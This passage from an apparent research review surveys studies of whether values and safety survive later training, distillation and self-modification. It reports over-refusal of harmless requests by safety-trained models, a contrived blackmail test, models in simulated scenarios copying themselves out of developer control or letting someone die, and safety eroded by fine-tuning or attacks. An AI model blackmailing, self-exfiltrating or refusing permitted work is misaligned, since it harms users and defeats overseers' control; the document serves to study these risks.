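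To see whether this was a general pattern, they tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing. Psychologists had compiled lists of words for *agency* (individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and *communion* (relationships, such as "friends" and "love"). The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

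These leanings are relative. The Llama models' ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Gemma models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the models that the reward models came from. The chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed it in the probabilities they gave to the same words, and so did the pretrained versions. To find the words on which two models differ most, they gave each word the score

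$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the first and second model give it. The log-ratio is, up to a constant, the reward that would turn the first model into the second, and DPO relies on the same relation. The factor in front keeps out words that neither model would use. If $p$ is 0.1 and $q$ is 0.5, the score is about 0.48. A word whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a larger log-ratio but a score close to zero.

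In all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama chat models, "Freedom" scored above "Love" when going from Gemma to Llama. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

They then trained their own reward models from the two small chat models, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. The gap became small only with about 100,000 pairs or more. Two exceptions suggest that this isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and it still differed from the others after about 100,000 pairs. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that group's method is designed to preserve the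 original model's ability to write.

This is unusually clean evidence of inheritance, because only the starting model changed. But it covers only one-word answers, and the new reward models started from chat models, so their leanings could come partly from chat training as well as pretraining. Christian and colleagues also did not train a chat model with these reward models, so their results don't show how much of the leaning would pass on to the next model.

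### Why later training might spare pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation for why a leaning from pretraining would survive so much later training. It argues that models are *elastic*, meaning that further fine-tuning undoes earlier fine-tuning much faster than it undoes pretraining.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ can be stored in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves more space overall by fitting a large dataset than a small one. Suppose it has learned a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and a still smaller third dataset is added. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,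 compression of the first two gets worse in roughly inverse proportion to their sizes:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{alignment}}}{\Delta_{\text{pretraining}}}\;\sim\;\frac{|D_{\text{pretraining}}|}{|D_{\text{alignment}}|}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the loss of compression on a dataset and $|D|$ is the dataset's size. With a trillion tokens of pretraining text and 100 million tokens of alignment text, the alignment text would lose about 10,000 times as much compression as the pretraining text. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

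The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and the researchers name this assumption as its main weakness. The ratio of 10,000 is therefore not a prediction for any real model.

Their first experiment tested whether it is easier to return a model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning than to move it to a later one. They divided a fine-tuning dataset into three parts, saved the model after training on each, and had the saved versions answer new prompts. Then they trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Training toward the earlier version gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three datasets and three Llama models. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159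 going from the second version to the first and 0.202 going from the first to the second. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean less resistance, though. Loss depends partly on how predictable the text is, and the two directions used different texts. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, training backwards would have had the lower loss even if resistance were equal in both directions.

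In the second experiment, which is more relevant to safety, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. A parallel test with positive and negative film reviews gave the same pattern. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text.

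Ji and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as a return to pretrained behaviour. But the second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so the models may instead have been moving towards the behaviour in the unsafe examples. Using harmless data in the second round would better distinguish the two explanations. The rebound force that Huang and colleagues derived, described earlier, may also explain why refusals can fall even when the new data are unrelated to refusing.

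Training on text that looks like pretraining data does not protect a value by itself either. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used documents to teach a chat model compassion for animals. The model initially did better than one taught with questions and answers, but this advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated fine-tuning examples.

### Which stage of training sets a model's stances

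Fine-tuning can still change values a great deal. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) followed four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through SFT and preference training. At regular intervals, each model answered each of 550 questions on 11 contested topics five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. A model's "value" on a topic was the set of averages of these probabilities over all its answers, and its "drift" was the change in those averages between two points in training.

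Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed stances early, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. That probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, but that of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. These shifts matched the slants of the datasets, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

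The WildChat result is also a case of distillation. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote answers in that dataset and often avoided taking sides. Developers use such data to teach a model to follow instructions, but the model also picks up the teacher's way of handling politics.

Preference training on two standard datasets changed much less. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances and differed mainly in style. On climate change, however, support rose by 20 points with PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and by 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. The researchers' description of the drift as "minimal to no" therefore doesn't fit every topic.

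To find out whether the data or the method limited the change, the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When Llama-3-3B was trained to prefer the supportive answers, DPO raised its support on immigration by 53 points, SimPO by 15, and PPO not at all. PPO penalizes departures from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed more drift. When the model was trained to prefer the opposing answers, DPO increased its opposition, but not enough to make opposition its main stance.

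These results help explain why traits grew in Roe and colleagues' continued DPO chains, where the preference pairs could contain the contrast that standard preference data mostly lack.

A test on much larger models also points to the early stages of training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that received SFT but no later training. They scored much like the released versions on several safety tests. The researchers conclude that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT combined, but they warn against assuming the same of other model families. The comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages.

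Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering SFT data to remove an unwanted trait often works surprisingly badly. It examines three "hereditary traits" of the SFT-only Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

### Successive releases of GPT, Qwen and Llama

Zhang and colleagues used their questionnaire to compare generations within model families, including GPT-2, GPT-4o and GPT-5. They report that answers from GPT, Qwen and Llama models clustered more tightly with each generation, and describe this as values consolidating over time.

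The evidence for steady consolidation is mostly visual, and the paper's own measurements of the spread of answers complicate it. The spread grew from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. Much of the apparent consolidation may come from including GPT-2, which had no chat training. GPT-2 may scatter its answers because it can't follow a questionnaire, in which case the scatter is weak evidence about its values.

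Answers that vary less can still change between models. Stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement, ranked first in all six GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, but the values in second and third place changed. Zhang and colleagues also found that chat training moved Qwen's answers towards the human average, but moved those of early Llama models in a quite different direction. A developer's choices can therefore change a model's values as well as narrow their range.

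### An audit of models and their successors

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined models' decisions instead of survey answers. Models received a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied. One comparison set Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua against the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

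Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and their successors a year later. The table shows how much more the models invested, on average, in founders from the elite universities. Declined investments count as zero. The figures in brackets are that premium divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

| Original and successor | Original's premium | Successor's premium |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966 (0.37) | €24,987 (0.34) |
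| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | €32,141 (0.42) | €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | €31,421 (0.24) | €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | €24,084 (0.23) | €19,691 (0.51) |

Every successor favoured the elite founders, but the size and form of the bias changed. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded them 7 percentage points more often and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. DeepSeek-V4 Pro funded them 33 points more often, but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. Mistral's premium shrank in euros but more than doubled relative to the spread of the amounts, because they varied much less.

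The two OpenAI models were the only ones tested on the same day. Their premiums in euros did not differ significantly after correction for the number of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's standardized premium also fell from 0.34 to 0.17 when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, so part of any difference between generations may be instability in a single model. GPT-4.1 also showed a different overall pattern of bias after a year under the same name.

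The audit measures one kind of favouritism, not values in general, and Facchini does not claim that this favouritism is unfair. It also doesn't show that successors inherited the bias from their predecessors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had no predecessor in the test, had a premium of 0.71. If models from five companies all favour elite universities, they may each have learned to do so from similar human text.

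### Why public releases cannot isolate inheritance

Comparing public releases doesn't easily show why a value persisted or disappeared, because between releases a company may change the pretraining data, the model's size, the fine-tuning methods and its view of how the model should behave. A new model may share a value with the old one because it trained on the old model's outputs, because both trained on the same web pages, or because the company decided to train the value in again. A value may disappear because it faded or because the company removed it on purpose.

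It can even be unclear which models a release descends from. DeepSeek-V3.1 preceded V4 as a product, but it was not necessarily V4's teacher, because V4 is a merger of specialist models.

A controlled test would train two successors from the same weights with the same methods, and include the predecessor's answers in only one successor's data. The difference between the two successors would measure what those answers passed on. Christian and colleagues controlled the data and varied the starting model, and Bhatia and colleagues did the reverse, but outsiders can't run either kind of experiment on the companies' closed models.

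### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Values can also change from one version of a system to the next without any training. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tools to write, test and replace their own system prompts. Across 54 runs, Stroganov instructed the models to improve themselves, make themselves happier, or do whatever they liked. Each run began with an empty system prompt and continued until the model signaled that it was finished or reached a limit.

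Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as stated values in most runs for each model, usually from the first prompt onwards. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. The wording was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt did not mention at least one of four basic values that an earlier one had included: honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 run ended with eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

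Whether a prompt keeps or drops a word doesn't show whether the model's conduct changed. GPT-4o rewrote its prompt about 100 times in one run. In 20 blind comparisons of answers written under consecutive GPT-4o prompts, the judge never had a consistent preference.

These runs changed the prompts and kept the weights fixed. The same trained model wrote every version, so whatever values its training had given it were fully present at each step. The experiment is therefore closer to a restarted chain than to a continued one, though even a restarted chain trains a new model every time. One would expect an unchanged model's values to stay stable, so their stability here doesn't show that values would survive repeated training.

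## Training methods meant to make alignment last

Replay and restricted updates protect a model only if the developer who fine-tunes it uses them. Other methods aim to make the original model's alignment durable, so that later developers need no precautions. Testing such a method requires giving the protected model and an unprotected one the same further training on other data.

### Rewarding good conduct in many domains

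In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to try to make alignment last. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 domains, such as medicine and law, that called for these traits. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the answer. They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and gave a control model the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

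The treated model did better than the control on 44 of 53 independent alignment evaluations and averaged a gain of 9.1 points across all 53. The gain came from the reward, since a third model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly. The treated model was also more cautious, refusing 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with the control's 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. On prompts that both models answered, it still scored higher in 19 of 20 evaluations.

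To test durability, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the treated model to give bad medical advice. They did the same to a version of the model from before reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. (HealthBench tests medical answers, and the Model Spec is OpenAI's set of rules for its models' conduct.)

| Evaluation | Before reinforcement learning | Treated model |
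|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the treated model's bad behavior spread much less to other areas. The training therefore seems to have limited emergent misalignment more than it kept the model from learning to give worse advice.

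The comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible, because the treated model had a full course of reinforcement learning, 95% of it on ordinary data, and the comparison model had none. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning in general may entrench good behavior. Giving the control model the same harmful fine-tuning would separate that general effect from the effect of the other 5% of the data.

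They did use that control in a test with harmful prompts. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the control's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the treated model's from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to act as a careful adviser helped both models about equally. The new data evidently added some resistance to harmful instructions, but a prompt doesn't change the weights, so this is only indirect evidence about how the model would respond to later training.

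### Pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI

Tendencies learned in pretraining can survive a good deal of later training, so a developer might try to instil alignment at that stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and acted either well or badly.

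Each test question described a similar situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The table shows how often each pretrained model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Covered situations | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
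| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 pairs. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time in the covered situations, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

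The advantage survived a large amount of further training, but that training included about 176,000 safety examples. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining can add to ordinary safety training, but it doesn't show whether the advantage would survive training that weakens safety. Despite the safety examples, post-training made the best model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the synthetic documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking, and the later safety examples, which dealt mostly with misuse.

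Pretraining on documents about misaligned AI had no such lasting effect in this experiment. After post-training, the model pretrained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the one pretrained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily once the model represents it clearly. Other ways of adding such documents did cause lasting harm, so pretraining data doesn't determine later behaviour by itself. The experiment also measured behaviour through choices between two written options, which is a limited test.

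Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could start from an existing base model. Average scores on seven capability tests fell by at most four points.

### Moving pretrained safety to another model

Another way to avoid the cost would be to pretrain one safe model and distil its safety into others. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, with SafeLM-1.7B as the teacher. For its pretraining data, SafeLM's developers had rewritten moderately unsafe web pages to be safer and turned the worst pages into refusals and educational articles. SafeLM's refusals held up well under later fine-tuning, but the model was otherwise weak, scoring 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%.

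The first student was SmolLM2-1.7B, the teacher's ordinary counterpart. It wrote continuations of prompts from the safety-pretraining data, and training minimized

$$0.7\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)\Big]+0.3\;L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first term is the on-policy reverse KL loss, summed over positions $t$ in the student's text $y$ and restricted to the student's most probable tokens. $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT loss on a standard set of chat and safety examples, which teaches the student to follow instructions and preserves its general abilities.

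Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned every model for one epoch on grade-school mathematics. The attack success rates (ASRs) below are averages over four sets of harmful requests, and the last column is the average of four capability tests run before the mathematics training.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained SafeLM, with standard safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
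| SmolLM2, standard safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy, conventionally safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| SmolLM2, off-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

All five models looked safe before the mathematics training. Afterwards, the only student that kept most of its safety had both a safety-pretrained teacher and on-policy training. Neither was enough by itself, which a comparison with standard training alone would not have shown.

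Shang and colleagues attribute the advantage of on-policy over off-policy distillation to the teacher correcting the student's own text. At points where the original SmolLM2 had used certain harmful words, on-policy distillation lowered the probability of those words far more than off-policy distillation did.

Transferring safety to a different model family was harder because the two models divide text into different tokens. Shang and colleagues grouped tokens that covered the same stretch of text and compared the groups. After the mathematics training, Llama-3.2-3B had an ASR of 11.6% with this method and 18.7% with standard safety training. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%. A simpler method that paired tokens by position left the 3B model at 23.6%, worse than standard safety training without the teacher.

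The protection was also weak against harmful data. When a tenth of the mathematics examples were replaced with harmful ones, the distilled SmolLM2 gave harmful answers to 51.0% of a separate set of harmful requests, compared with 57.4% for the model with standard safety training. When a fifth or more were replaced, the two models did about equally badly. SafeLM's rate was still 23.2% when a fifth of the data was harmful, so one round of distillation had lost much of the teacher's durability. Using the student as the next teacher might lose more, but Shang and colleagues did not test a second round. Their main comparisons also leave out over-refusal.

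### Distillation after unlearning

Distillation can also help remove knowledge that developers don't want a model to have. *Unlearning* trains a model to behave as if it lacked certain knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. It often only suppresses the knowledge, which a little further training can restore. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) trained randomly initialized student models on the outputs of models that had been through unlearning. The unlearned knowledge was harder to restore in the students than in their teachers.

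The teacher's weights may still contain the knowledge, but its outputs don't show it, so a student that starts from random weights would have little to learn it from. A student that starts from the teacher's weights would inherit the hidden knowledge. The same reasoning suggests that distillation into a fresh model could remove a bad habit that safety training had only suppressed, but could also lose a good disposition that the teacher rarely expressed.

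Shang and colleagues tried a related method on a student model, Zephyr-7B, that already had knowledge of hazardous biology. Their teacher was Deep Ignorance, whose developers had removed that material from its pretraining data. They distilled the teacher into Zephyr-7B and compared the result with a Zephyr that had undergone a standard form of unlearning. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 28.1% to 36.3% in the model with standard unlearning, but only from 31.3% to 32.0% in the distilled model.

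The distilled model had forgotten less to begin with and was worse at general tasks, averaging 51.4% compared with 56.9%. The later training was also on mathematics, so these figures don't show how well the method would resist someone who retrained the model on biology.

### Safety training on a model's own text

Safety training often makes reasoning models worse at reasoning. Three recent methods are meant to reduce this loss by training the model on its own text or by changing only a few of its predictions. All three use a fixed teacher made from the original model, which avoids the feedback loop that made recursive self-distillation unsafe.

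In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tell the original model that a prompt is harmful and instruct it to refuse. The model writes its reasoning and answer, and a safety classifier discards unsafe responses. The model then trains on the remaining responses, with the instruction removed, and on its own ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

The argument for using the model's own text starts from how little its behaviour has to change. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution over responses to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of those responses that the classifier accepts, and $p^+$ the distribution of the accepted ones. Any target distribution $r$ that contains only accepted responses satisfies

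$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The first term is the smallest divergence possible when giving only safe answers. If the classifier accepts 40% of the model's responses, this term is about 0.92. The second term is zero only when $r$ matches the model's own safe answers, so using a different teacher usually increases the total. The refusal instruction also changes the wording of the answers and increases the total on harmful prompts, though it may add less than another teacher would. A small divergence means that training has less to change, but it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its abilities.

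The results mostly fit the argument. On Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe lowered the average reasoning score from 45.0% to 44.0%, while SafeChain, which uses answers from DeepSeek-R1, lowered it to 39.9%. ThinkSafe also reduced harmful answers more than SafeChain did on all three tests. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when it trained on answers from an R1-distilled model, even though the two models were similar in size. But on Qwen3-8B, several methods that used another model's answers preserved reasoning slightly better than ThinkSafe did.

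*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) restricts training to a small part of the vocabulary. The teacher is the original model with the refusal direction added to its activations. The student answers 100 harmful prompts and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for only the 50 tokens that the added direction most consistently makes more likely. Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and its average capability score stayed about the same. Llama-3-8B's attack success rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. Training on the whole vocabulary damaged that model's mathematics and coding more than training on the 50 tokens did.

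In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) train the student only at selected positions in the text. The teacher is the original model with a refusal instruction, and the selected positions, about 2% of the text, are those where its preferred token signals a turn towards refusal, a question about the user's intent, or a risk. Most of the other differences between teacher and student concern style, so training on them changes the model without making it safer. The researchers also cut the student's answers short at first, because the teacher can seldom make an answer safe after a long harmful start.

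On Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the share of harmful requests handled safely from 54.4% to 91.2%, compared with 83.5% for ordinary on-policy self-distillation. The average reasoning score fell by 1.1 points instead of 2.3. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.2% to 6.2%, and in a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 they rose from 1.4% to 14.6%.

None of the three groups fine-tuned its models again in the main experiments, so it isn't known how long the added safety lasts. The closest evidence comes from the experiment on SmolLM2, where on-policy distillation from a teacher with only standard safety training gave no lasting protection. The teachers in these three methods also rely on safety that a model has already learned, and Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues both note that their methods need such a model to start from. However, the teachers differ from the one used with SmolLM2,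 so that result may not apply to these methods. A change small enough to preserve a model's other abilities might also be easy to undo.

### Ordinary answers during and after alignment training

Training a model on its own text can preserve its abilities or remove its alignment, depending on when the training happens. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied Qwen3-32B models trained to follow a written philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make the models less self-interested. To measure self-interest, they counted how often a model in simulated scenarios let someone die or copied itself out of its developer's control.

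Training on Claude's responses taught the models the philosophy but also made them worse at GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. De la Fuente and Conmy mixed in general questions that Qwen had answered itself. This is a form of replay, which the three-task experiments used to protect refusals rather than ability. Mixing in the questions from the start restored most of the lost GPQA accuracy and kept misconduct low, while adding them only after the alignment training restored accuracy but weakened the alignment. Another Claude model's answers to the same questions didn't restore accuracy, so the benefit depended on which model wrote the answers.

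They then tested durability with a separate round of training on general questions answered by the student. If $m$ is the rate of misconduct, the share of the alignment effect lost is

$$\frac{m_{\text{after}}-m_{\text{aligned}}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{aligned}}}$$

At its worst point, a model that had learned the philosophy only through SFT had lost 88% of the effect, compared with 39% for a model that had first trained on documents explaining it. GPQA accuracy recovered in both models, so a developer who tracked only ability would have thought the extra training had succeeded.

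Each figure comes from a single run. The result differs from that of the experiment on compassion for animals, where the advantage of training on documents did not last. Mixing in the student's own answers from the start also seemed to help the alignment survive, but de la Fuente and Conmy treat the evidence as suggestive.

If the answers in this experiment came from the original Qwen3-32B, the loss is consistent with the finding that Llama changed little when it trained on its own answers. The training would have distilled the original model back into its aligned successor, which picked up some of the original's behavior.

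De la Fuente and Conmy tested only SFT, leaving open whether alignment survives later reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. The other experiments don't answer this either, because Tice and colleagues followed pretraining with SFT and DPO, and Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed their alignment data into reinforcement learning instead of training on it beforehand. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) gives a partial answer. It trained models on documents explaining the reasons for good conduct, and according to Jagadeesh and colleagues, some of the benefits persisted through subsequent reinforcement learning.
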